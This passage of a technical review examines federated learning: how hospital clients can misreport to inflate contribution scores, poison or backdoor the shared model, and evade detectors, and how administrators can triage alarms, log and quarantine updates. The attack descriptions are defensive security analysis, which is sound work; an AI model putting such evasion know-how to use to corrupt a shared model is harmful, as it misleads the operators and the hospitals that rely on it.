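The researchers also measured the distance between each set of scores and the Shapley scores, after subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the mean. According to the formulas, this should make the Fair-Private and Everybody-Else scores identical, but on skin lesions their distances were 0.11 and 0.34. The code or the normalisation must differ from the printed description.

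In another test, one of nine clients trained on false labels while the rest had clean IID data. Over ten runs, the new scores ranked this client last almost as often as the Shapley approximation did, and more often than leave-one-out. But some client always has the lowest score, so the test doesn't show whether a server could recognise a round with no attacker. The client with false labels also appears to have reported its measurements honestly, and a server can't assume that an attacker would.

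### Misreporting under Everybody-Else

The paper's proof that a client cannot manipulate its own score is that client $i$ could falsify only the two figures it measures, and neither appears in $e_i$. This is correct for $e_i$, but the final score divides $e_i$ by a sum that includes the other clients' scores, and client $i$'s report affects those.

Suppose C reports the same figures as A and B, a gain of 50 alone and 40 for the others. Its $e_i$ stays at 11.5, but those of A and B fall from 19 to 11.5. After rescaling, all three get 18.7, so C has raised its score from 13.0 by lowering the others' $e_i$. The lie wouldn't stand out to the server, since all three reports match. The same lie would raise C's Fair-Private score from 2.4 to 18.7, so Everybody-Else reduces the reward for lying but doesn't remove it.

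Without the rescaling, the proof would hold for the final score, but the score would no longer satisfy efficiency. Any score with a fixed total can be manipulated, because a client that lowers everyone else's share raises its own.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower other clients' scores. In a test with six clients and brain scans, they measured that one client's report accounted for 27% to 31% of every other client's score, while another's accounted for 13% to 15%. Under their formula, the clients that contribute least report the largest values, so the clients with the most to gain from lying also have the most influence. The researchers suggest replacing the sum with a median or looking for anomalous reports, but they tested neither. They assume that clients do not work together.

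Two earlier methods avoid self-reporting but suit other conditions. According to the same paper, FedGT shows the server the summed updates of chosen subgroups, so each client's update is hidden among fewer others. Quality Inference relies on different clients taking part in different rounds, so it wouldn't work in a federation of hospitals that all take part in every round.

### Data that clients supply again

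Self-reporting can be a problem even without secure aggregation. A server that retrains models to calculate scores has to ask clients to train on their data again, and they may not use the same data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, studied this problem for scores that value separate blocks of each client's data.

A condition borrowed from auction theory is that each client should expect to do best by being honest. If scores are additive and efficient, this requires a client's total score to depend only on groups that contain all of its data or none of it. The proof assumes that each client believes its full dataset produces the best model it can offer. A client that held back good data would break this assumption.

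Truth-Shapley first calculates an ordinary Shapley value for each client as a whole, then divides it among that client's blocks of data with a second Shapley calculation. In the tests, three clients held 11 or 12 blocks between them. In ordinary federated learning, misreporting raised a client's total by 139% under a block-level Shapley value and by 0% under Truth-Shapley. Under the block-level value, misreporting also led the server to choose worse data, and the accuracy of a model trained on the two highest-valued blocks fell from 89.9% to 83.5%. With Truth-Shapley, accuracy was 90.6% whether or not the client misreported.

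The 0% result follows from the definition, because the misreporting tested changes only groups that Truth-Shapley ignores when calculating a client's total. The practical advice is still useful. A server that scores whole clients already meets the condition, and a server that recombines stored updates never has to request the data again.

### Resemblance to the combined update

A server without a validation set can score a client by how closely its update resembles the combined one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tried to make this kind of score robust. Their method, FRECA, estimates a "true" update as follows:

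1. The server starts with an estimate and measures each update's distance from it.
2. It gives each update a weight proportional to one divided by that distance, and averages the updates with these weights.
3. It uses the average as the new estimate and repeats until the estimate settles.

The result is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A client's final weight is its first score. In the five-client example used for Krum, client 5, which could be an attacker or the only children's hospital, would get a weight of about 1%.

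The second score, net contribution, multiplies a client's weighting by its distance and gives more credit for a smaller result. But the experiments use a weighting that is inversely proportional to the distance, so the product is the same for every client, and each of the eight should always get 12.5%. For images of clothing, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report lower net contributions for attackers, which the formula can't produce once the estimate has settled.

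FRECA's weights identified attackers better than leave-one-out and the Shapley value did. When one of eight clients with IID data multiplied its parameters by a factor such as 10, its weight fell to nearly zero, while the other two methods did not identify it. With two attackers and images of clothing, those two methods ranked the attackers above the honest clients. FRECA took 1.5 seconds per round, compared with 18 for leave-one-out and 292 for the exact Shapley value.

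All the attack tests used IID data. In a test without attackers, six clients held one class each and two clients held two classes each. Those two had twice as much data as the others and got the lowest weights. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the weights identify outliers, but a server using low weights to find attackers would have flagged the two clients with the most data, neither of which was an attacker.

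The studies above didn't test clients that adapt to the score. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that clients with low-quality data could get high scores under five scoring methods, and that six countermeasures were inadequate.

Similarity scores can also mislead without any dishonesty, because a client that resembles a bad combined update scores high. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave five clients increasing amounts of label noise, from none for the first to completely random labels for the fifth. With FedAvg, a similarity score ranked them correctly, from 0.215 down to 0.173. With Krum, the clean client scored 0.188 and the client with random labels 0.212. The researchers suspect that Krum, which keeps only one update, had trouble choosing when nearly every client was noisy.

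### The validation set

Scores computed by testing models on a validation set don't depend on resemblance, but a client can score higher if it knows the validation data. In experiments by Pejo and colleagues, an attacker needed the whole validation set to raise its own score, but only 1% to 3% of it to lower a competitor's. They also assumed that the attacker could see the other clients' updates, so the results apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

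Lowering a competitor's score worked better on non-IID data, because a client with unusual data is easier to single out, so the trauma centre would be an easy target. However, repeated attempts harmed the global model enough that ordinary monitoring would detect the damage. Clients that raised their own scores often improved the model instead, and Pejo and colleagues ask whether this should count as an attack. Such a client has earned its score by the agreed measure, but an administrator still cannot rely on the score to judge the quality of the client's data.

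These results count against the scores designed for secure aggregation, which require the server to give its test set to every client. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and act selfishly only when they report, but a client that has the test set could train on it. The server could keep a second test set private and compare the global model's accuracy on the two. A large gap would show that some client had trained on the shared set, but not which one.

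### Reference inputs and heat maps

SHERPA depends on the reference inputs that the server uses to examine each client's model. A client that knew these inputs in advance would only need to behave normally on them to escape detection. The server can make this harder by choosing the inputs at random after the updates arrive. FLForensics already has this protection because its second input is chosen only after training. Attackers can still evade FLForensics in other ways, such as by poisoning only some rounds.

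The attribution may be wrong even with good inputs. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) found that malicious clients can degrade a federated model's heat maps while its accuracy holds up. An administrator who checked only accuracy would have no warning that the model had not relied on the highlighted part of a scan.

Heat maps can also become unreliable without an attacker. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on models that detect faked images, using AOPC, a measure of how far a model's output falls when the regions marked as most important are removed. With extremely uneven client data, accuracy was 78.4%, and the paper concludes that the explanations cannot be trusted. With moderately uneven data, accuracy was 94.4%, but AOPC had already dropped by a statistically significant amount. Despite this drop, the paper considers heat maps at that level no worse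 than those of a model trained on pooled data.

It recommends AOPC as a routine check. A server should run it before using a heat map as evidence against a client, especially in a federation of specialised hospitals, where the data may be very uneven.

### How much to tell a rejected client

A client needs to know the reason for a rejection to contest it. If the server returns only "rejected", a hospital can't correct a mistake in its labels or show that there wasn't one. The trauma centre needs to know that the server rejected its update because of its fracture cases before it can explain that it treats more fractures than anyone else.

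But a detailed reason also helps an attacker, as the example with Multi-Krum's limit showed. Examples from the validation set could help the attacker attack a competitor's score.

Secrecy isn't a reliable defence either. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), about people who adjust their applications to satisfy an automated decision rule, argues that keeping the rule secret leads them to try to learn it and then game it. It quotes an earlier warning that outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. A federated client that can tell whether the server used its update may get a new decision every round, which gives it many chances to learn.

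Disclosing part of a decision rule can work better than disclosing all of it or none. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker that truthfully narrows down the possible rules without revealing the exact one. Applicants change their behaviour only if the improved chance of acceptance makes it worthwhile. In some cases, partial disclosure gives more accurate decisions than full disclosure because it helps qualified applicants enough to pass, but not unqualified ones.

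Suppose acceptance is worth 1 unit of utility to every client, and the server has rejected an update because of one of ten classes. An honest hospital can investigate and correct one class with a loss of 0.2 units, while an attacker can disguise its work on one class with a loss of 0.6.

| The server says | Chance of picking the right class | Honest hospital (cost 0.2) | Attacker (cost 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
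| "Rejected" | 0.1 | gives up | gives up |
| "The problem is in one of these two classes" | 0.5 | corrects the mistake | gives up |
| "The problem is in this class" | 1 | corrects the mistake | adapts |

The middle answer is best here because correcting an honest mistake is easier than disguising an attack. The opposite is true for the trauma centre, as it is for the children's hospital that Multi-Krum rejected, so a hint about the rule would help an attacker more than an honest hospital. The trauma centre needs someone to consider evidence about its patients.

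A federation has at least three intermediate options:

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse reasons | honest clients can correct some mistakes during training | repeated rejections may reveal the rest | in Cohen and colleagues' theoretical model, not in federated learning |
| Full reasons after training | attackers can't use them in the same run | honest clients can't correct mistakes in time | apparently not |
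| Independent reviewer | can examine the full reason and the client's evidence without passing details on | takes time and requires another trusted party | apparently not |

Delayed disclosure suits disputes about payment, because the federation can correct a payment later. It is less suitable for a hospital that FLDetector has excluded from the whole run, since the model will have finished training without its patients' data. Such a hospital could receive a coarse reason immediately and ask a reviewer to examine the details. The reviewer might visit the hospital and compare a sample of its scans with their labels, which the server cannot do. Under secure aggregation, however, the reviewer would have no individual update to examine unless the hospital had kept a copy and could prove that it matched the update it sent.

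## What an administrator can do with these explanations during training

An independent reviewer might need a week to visit a hospital and look at its scans, while a training round might last ten minutes. In the meantime, the server has to do something with the hospital's updates. The right response depends on how early the alarm comes and how likely it is to be false.

### When the answer arrives

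Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and SHERPA screen updates before the server combines them, so a rejected update never enters the global model. Most contribution scores are also available within the round, although the early ones are noisy. FLDetector and LayerCAM-AE need several rounds of evidence before they flag a client, and GShield needs its safe rounds first. Until then, the server may be averaging poisoned updates into the global model.

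FedDebug, TraceFL and FLForensics start only after somebody notices a problem. An administrator can use FedDebug or TraceFL during training if a hospital reports a high loss or the model gets a validation scan wrong. But a backdoor causes no such symptom until somebody submits an input containing the trigger, which will probably happen after training ends.

| Answer arrives | Method | Reported cost |
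|---|---|---|
| Within the round | FedOwen | 0.2 seconds for ten clients |
| Within the round | FRECA | 1.5 seconds |
| Within the round | SHERPA | 16 seconds for 20 clients on MNIST |
| Within five rounds | FedAttr | 6.3% more training time |
| After a suspected fault | FedDebug | 1.1 seconds (about 2% of a round's training time in an earlier test) |
| After a prediction | TraceFL | 3.7 seconds |
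| After an attacked input turns up | FLForensics | 15 gigabytes of stored updates for CIFAR-10 |

These figures come from different machines and models, so they allow only a rough comparison. SHERPA's 16 seconds would take up less than 3% of a ten-minute round. At the same speed, it would need over 13 minutes for 1,000 clients, longer than the round, unless the server divided the work among several machines.

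People judge alerts much more slowly than a server does. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial at Microsoft in which security analysts took about two minutes to judge each suspicious email. The paper's table gives the times in seconds, but the unit is almost certainly minutes, because two seconds is too short to open a folder of screenshots and attachments. At two minutes each, an administrator could check five alerts in a ten-minute round, but deciding whether a hospital has unusual patients takes longer than reading an email. The server therefore has to make the first decision automatically, and it should choose an action that the administrator can reverse.

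### False alarms among 1,000 clients

Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious. The table applies two pairs of error rates that Sandeepa and colleagues measured for SHERPA, one on network traffic and one on images of clothing.

| | 98% detected, 24.4% false positives | 92% detected, 6% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients flagged | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Honest clients flagged | 241.6 | 59.4 |
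| Share of flagged clients that are malicious | 4% | 13% |
| Time to review all flags at two minutes each | 8.4 hours | 2.3 hours |

This example is only illustrative, because Sandeepa and colleagues measured these rates with half the clients malicious. SHERPA might do worse with few attackers, because its cut-off is the average number of suspicion points. If half the clients are attackers with ten points each, the average is at least 5, and an honest client with two points stays below the cut-off. If 1% are attackers, they add only 0.1 to the average, so the server would probably exclude the same honest client.

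For half of the flags to be correct at 92% detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%. A server could try to reach that rate by accusing a client only after flagging it in two rounds. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the server would accuse 8.5 attackers and 3.6 honest clients on average, and 70% of its accusations would be correct. But if the same 59 honest clients were flagged in both rounds, as clients with rare data tend to be, fewer than 13% would be correct. An administrator can tell which case is closer by counting how often the same clients are flagged.

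With a 6% false positive rate, automatically excluding every flagged client would remove about 6.5 honest clients for each attacker. Automatic exclusion makes sense only if keeping an attacker does at least 6.5 times as much harm as losing an honest client. With a 24.4% false positive rate, keeping an attacker would have to do about 25 times as much harm.

### Tools for watching federated training

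An administrator has to pick out the few real attackers from a list of mostly honest clients, and several visual tools look useful for this. FATEBoard, a dashboard used in industry, shows logs, metrics and evaluation results, but *VFLens* (2022) notes that it does not support detailed inspection of samples and features. HFLens, also described in *VFLens*, lets the user move between an overview, a single round and a single client, look for possible anomalies, and compare contributions. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) tracks clients' behaviour throughout training, which makes groups of outliers visible. SHERPA's software also displays the clusters of attribution maps.

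*HetVis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for clients instead of the server. The tool groups the records on which the federated model disagrees with a model that the client trained alone. A trauma centre could use it to see, for example, that most of the disagreements are about fractures. *HetVis* reports that expert reviews and a comparative study demonstrate the tool's effectiveness, but it is designed to explore differences in data, not to find attackers.

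*Visualizing the Shadows* (2024) is closer to the administrator's task. It plots five clients' updates in three dimensions, round by round, so users can see how poisoned updates move. However, users know from the start which clients are malicious, so they learn what poisoning looks like without having to detect it.

A limited search found no study in which administrators tried to detect poisoned updates, with or without explanations. A detector's accuracy doesn't show how well administrators would do, because they may ignore a correct explanation or believe a wrong one.

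### Evidence from security analysts

The closest evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts decide which automated alarms are real. Many of the alarms are false, as in a large federation. Unlike these analysts, who can look at the suspicious email or network log, a federated administrator can't look at a client's data.

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), a pilot study, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues recorded how analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, used explanation tools in their real work. The analysts did not use the tools much, and the tools did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers concluded that designers need to consider how analysts work and how inclined they are to trust explanations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026),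 a survey, similarly reports that an explanation's value depends more on how well it fits into existing work than on the tool itself.

Bono's trial is the largest experiment. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. The first saw emails in random order with no help. The second saw the verdicts and short explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, with the emails it considered malicious listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know about the agent.

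Analysts with full access found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming they skipped every email the agent had cleared. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. This suggests that a federation's administrator may benefit more from a good ranking of which clients to investigate than from a detailed explanation of each one.

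Bono also planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue: a malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and a harmless one that it had supposedly flagged. He gave the malicious email a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email. The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict.

| Email | Analysts without help | Analysts who saw verdicts and explanations |
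|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be chance. Bono reasonably takes them as evidence that analysts don't simply approve the agent's accusations. But the results show no sign that the explanations helped analysts reject false accusations, which would be most of a federated administrator's work.

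The last row is more worrying because analysts missed malicious emails much more often when they saw a convincing explanation of why the email was harmless. In a federation, a backdoor client's attribution maps may look normal on every reference input, and an administrator who saw them might stop investigating. The trial can't separate the effects of the explanation and the verdict because the analysts saw both.

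People also seem to trust explanations for reasons other than accuracy. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept the output of less accurate models if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

### Which explanations work better

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind.

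| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence score with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Counterfactual reasons, like the one for Multi-Krum in an earlier section, therefore did fairly well but took the most effort. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Rajhans's study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four was better than no explanation. She also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

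Showing an administrator less data may help. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, to classify network alerts. Participants were right 65.4% of the time when they saw all the available data and 86.5% of the time when they saw only the data an AI assistant had selected. With the selected data, they took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187.

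On alerts chosen to represent false positives, accuracy rose from 0% to 53.8% (7 of 13 answers). Participants apparently had SHAP explanations in both conditions, so the improvement probably came from the selection. In a third condition, where they could switch back to all the data, accuracy fell to 65.4% again, though everyone did this part last and may have been tired. For SHERPA, the equivalent would be showing an administrator the two maps that conflict instead of all ten.

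An administrator also has to justify the decision to the client. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own operations centre. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a decision correctly. A federated administrator could likewise be right to exclude a hospital but give it a reason that doesn't help it fix the problem.

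Explanations still take work to interpret. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes interviews with 32 security professionals. AI tools gave them fewer alerts to handle but more confidence scores and evidence to interpret.

The test suggested earlier for SHERPA's maps could use Bono's design, with a control group that sees only a list of flagged clients. It should also include attackers that the detector missed. Comparing the groups would show whether the explanations led to fewer wrong exclusions.

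### What the log should hold

Suppose Multi-Krum rejects the trauma centre's update in round 41. To examine the decision later, the administrator needs records that the server made at the time.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The update, signed by the hospital with the round number | showing what the hospital sent, and when |
| The global model at the start of the round | repeating the hospital's training |
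| The rule, its settings, and the other updates or their distances | rerunning the decision |
| Selected clients and the weight each received | working out the update's effect on the model |
| Accuracy for each class before and after the round | seeing who gained and who lost |
| Reference inputs, random numbers and added noise | reproducing explanations and the new global model |
| The administrator's decision and the evidence behind it | reviewing the decision |

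Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting. These records would also show whether anyone uses the explanations. The stored updates need the same privacy safeguards as the FLForensics archive.

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* recommends records that let an auditor check decisions without rerunning all of training and tell client misconduct from server misconduct. It suggests linking the records to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both date from 2023 and cover AI systems in general, so a federation still has to decide what to record in each round. The survey lists review tools for investigators as future work, along with research on which records auditors find useful.

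A server could also alter its own log. *FedXChain* (Atmoko, Pramono and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder. After every round, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the global model, a summary of SHAP values, each client's scores and the previous round's hash. If someone changed an old record, its hash would no longer match. But the hash doesn't cover the individual updates, so a hospital couldn't use it to prove what it had sent. The experiments used ten simulated clients on one machine.

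Their system also shows how an explanation can turn into a penalty. For each client, it calculates a divergence $D$ between the client's SHAP values and the federation's average, then a trust score and a weight:

$$T = 0.5\,\text{accuracy} + 0.3\,e^{-D} + 0.2\,\text{consistency}, \qquad \text{weight} \propto T\,(1-\lambda D)$$

Suppose two hospitals have an accuracy of 0.9 and perfect consistency, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.5. A general hospital with a divergence of 0.2 gets a weight proportional to 0.81. A trauma centre with a divergence of 1 gets 0.38, less than half as much, although its model is just as accurate. Atmoko and colleagues write that high divergence may indicate "unique local patterns that may be worth preserving", but their formula reduces the influence of those patterns.

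### Telling rare data from poisoning

The administrator should start by rerunning the rule on the stored updates, in case the rejection was a software error. If the server gets the same result, the next step is to rebuild the round's model with the trauma centre's update and compare accuracy for each class. These are the patterns to look for:

| Check | Rare but honest data | Labelling mistake | Deliberate poisoning |
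|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by class | fractures improve, while other classes may get worse | the mislabelled classes get worse | a backdoor may change nothing |
| Attribution maps | the model relies on sensible parts of the scan | two classes may look swapped | may match a mistake, or look normal without the trigger |
| Earlier rounds | unusual from the start | may begin with a change of software | may begin at any time |
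| A sample of the hospital's scans | correct labels, many fractures | wrong labels | wrong labels or added marks, unless the attacker hides them |

A sudden change in behaviour isn't proof of an attack, since a hospital may have opened a new ward or bought a new scanner.

A reviewer who visits the hospital can also train the stored global model on the hospital's data and compare the result with the signed update. A close match would show that the hospital hadn't altered the update after training, so any poisoning would have to be in the data, where the reviewer can look for wrong labels and unexplained marks. This test works only if the hospital has kept the same data and training settings. It is impractical for phones, so a large phone network has to rely on automatic limits.

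### Holding, down-weighting, excluding and restoring

The safest first response is to quarantine the update, which means leaving it out of the average but keeping a copy. The hospital stays in the federation. If the alarm was false, the federation has lost one hospital's contribution to one round. The loss is much greater if the quarantine lasts for many rounds, especially when no other hospital has many fracture cases.

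Down-weighting is suitable when the evidence against an update is weak and the update seems useful. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) keeps flagged clients at a lower weight for several rounds, so that an attacker doesn't regain full influence after one normal round. The method detects sudden changes in the loss that each client reports, so it would miss an attacker that reported an ordinary loss while training a backdoor.

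Lowering a client's weight also does little unless the server limits the size of updates. In the first section's example, the attacker could offset a halved weight by sending −2.40 instead of −1.20.

The administrator should exclude a client only if there is evidence besides the alarm, such as false labels in the sample or an update that the reviewer can't reproduce and the hospital can't explain. The server can then return to a stored model from before the first suspicious update and continue without that client. If an attack starts in round 100 and the administrator confirms it in round 300, the server has to repeat 200 rounds, so it is worth investigating the most influential clients first. If a hospital mislabelled its data by mistake, the administrator should give it time to correct the labels instead of banning it permanently.

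If the review clears the trauma centre, the server should ask it to train again from the current global model, because its stored update was computed from an older one. The administrator should also adjust the rule, or it will flag the centre again in the next round. A complete exemption would be dangerous if someone later compromised the centre. A narrower exemption could allow larger changes in how the model recognises fractures, keep the limits on everything else, and expire after a fixed number of rounds unless the reviewer renews it.
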